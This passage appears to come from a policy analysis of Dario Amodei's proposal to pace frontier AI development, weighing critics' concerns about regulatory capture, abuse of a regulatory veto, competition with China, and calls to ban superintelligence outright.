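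Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan would let the leading companies write the rules and then shut out challengers that can't afford "armies of lawyers" (reported by Freedom Bunker). In a related charge, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

Some rules favor large companies more than others. Audits and reports have fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California does by applying its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A capability threshold, by contrast, stops the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up. An antitrust exemption is the most worrying, because it would let the leading companies decide among themselves how fast to compete.

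Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for suspicion. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay, but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. That bill, which the industry drafted in October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make his five principles a top priority. He also wants states to remain free to adopt stricter rules and opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Bullock says he will believe it when Anthropic publicly backs a strong bill.

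### Could a regulator abuse a veto?

Le Pogam also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. An official who can block a model could favour a friendly company, punish a hostile one or demand a say in models' answers about politics. Amodei had partly anticipated this in June. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he wanted to limit the blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also asked for guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

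Governments already have similar powers over drugs and aircraft, and few people want to abolish those powers because officials might misuse them. AI regulators would have a harder job, because experts disagree about how to test for loss of control, and vague tests leave more room for abuse. The risk of abuse would be lower if regulators published their criteria, companies could appeal quickly to a court, orders expired unless renewed, and the testers were separate from the officials who decide.

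The opposite failure may be more likely. A government that sees AI as a race has a strong incentive to approve its own companies' models, so its veto would do little to slow them down.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead in other ways while its companies take more care. He wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and make it harder to steal or distil American models. As an earlier section explained, the present lead leaves room for some delay, and China would probably slow down too if it had fewer American advances to copy.

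Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the September plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times called Amodei's appeal an attempt to "curb China's AI development".

But the two governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. They could later use it to discuss limits, although the hotline itself doesn't slow anyone down. It also requires much less trust than inspections of each other's data centres would.

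Punto Informatico notes that the new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances of a US law, but that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so until 2029 a binding federal limit on the pace of AI development needs either his support or many Republican votes. States could act sooner, unless Congress overrides their laws.

### Is pacing too weak?

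Some critics think no speed is safe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't choose what an AI will want, because they train it without understanding how it works inside. They also argue that nobody would survive a superintelligence's first failure and be able to learn from it. On this view, slowing down only postpones the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence. It would require monitoring of any site with more than about eight top-end chips and allow military force against violators as a last resort.

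The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence only until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

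OpenAI's position sounds similar to the Statement's in places, as when it writes that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future. But under OpenAI's plan, companies keep building until they reach a threshold and then show that their safeguards are good enough. The Statement would require them to convince scientists and the public before they started to build superintelligence.

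Amodei rejects even a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Zvi objects that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build it safely, or how Anthropic would find out in time to stop if that belief were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined, since the fear of authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

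The disagreement depends largely on whether evaluators can tell that a model is safe before anyone builds or uses it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think evaluators can't do this reliably. If they're right, a threshold system could become "safety-washing", in which companies continue just as dangerously but with official approval. Amodei's plan works only if tests can catch a dangerous model, while a ban only requires inspectors to find large training runs, which is easier.

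A ban is harder in other ways. It would have to cover every country able to build superintelligence, and as training methods became more efficient, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller data centres. It would also need a definition of superintelligence that regulators could apply before one existed. If the definition were too broad, the ban would prevent useful systems, and if it were too narrow, companies could come very close to superintelligence without breaking the ban.

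Pacing and prohibition both require inspectors inside companies, records of where the most powerful chips are, and a government able to stop a training run. Putting these in place would not commit a country to either policy. If evaluators then found that they couldn't tell safe models from dangerous ones, governments would have the means to turn a delay into a ban.
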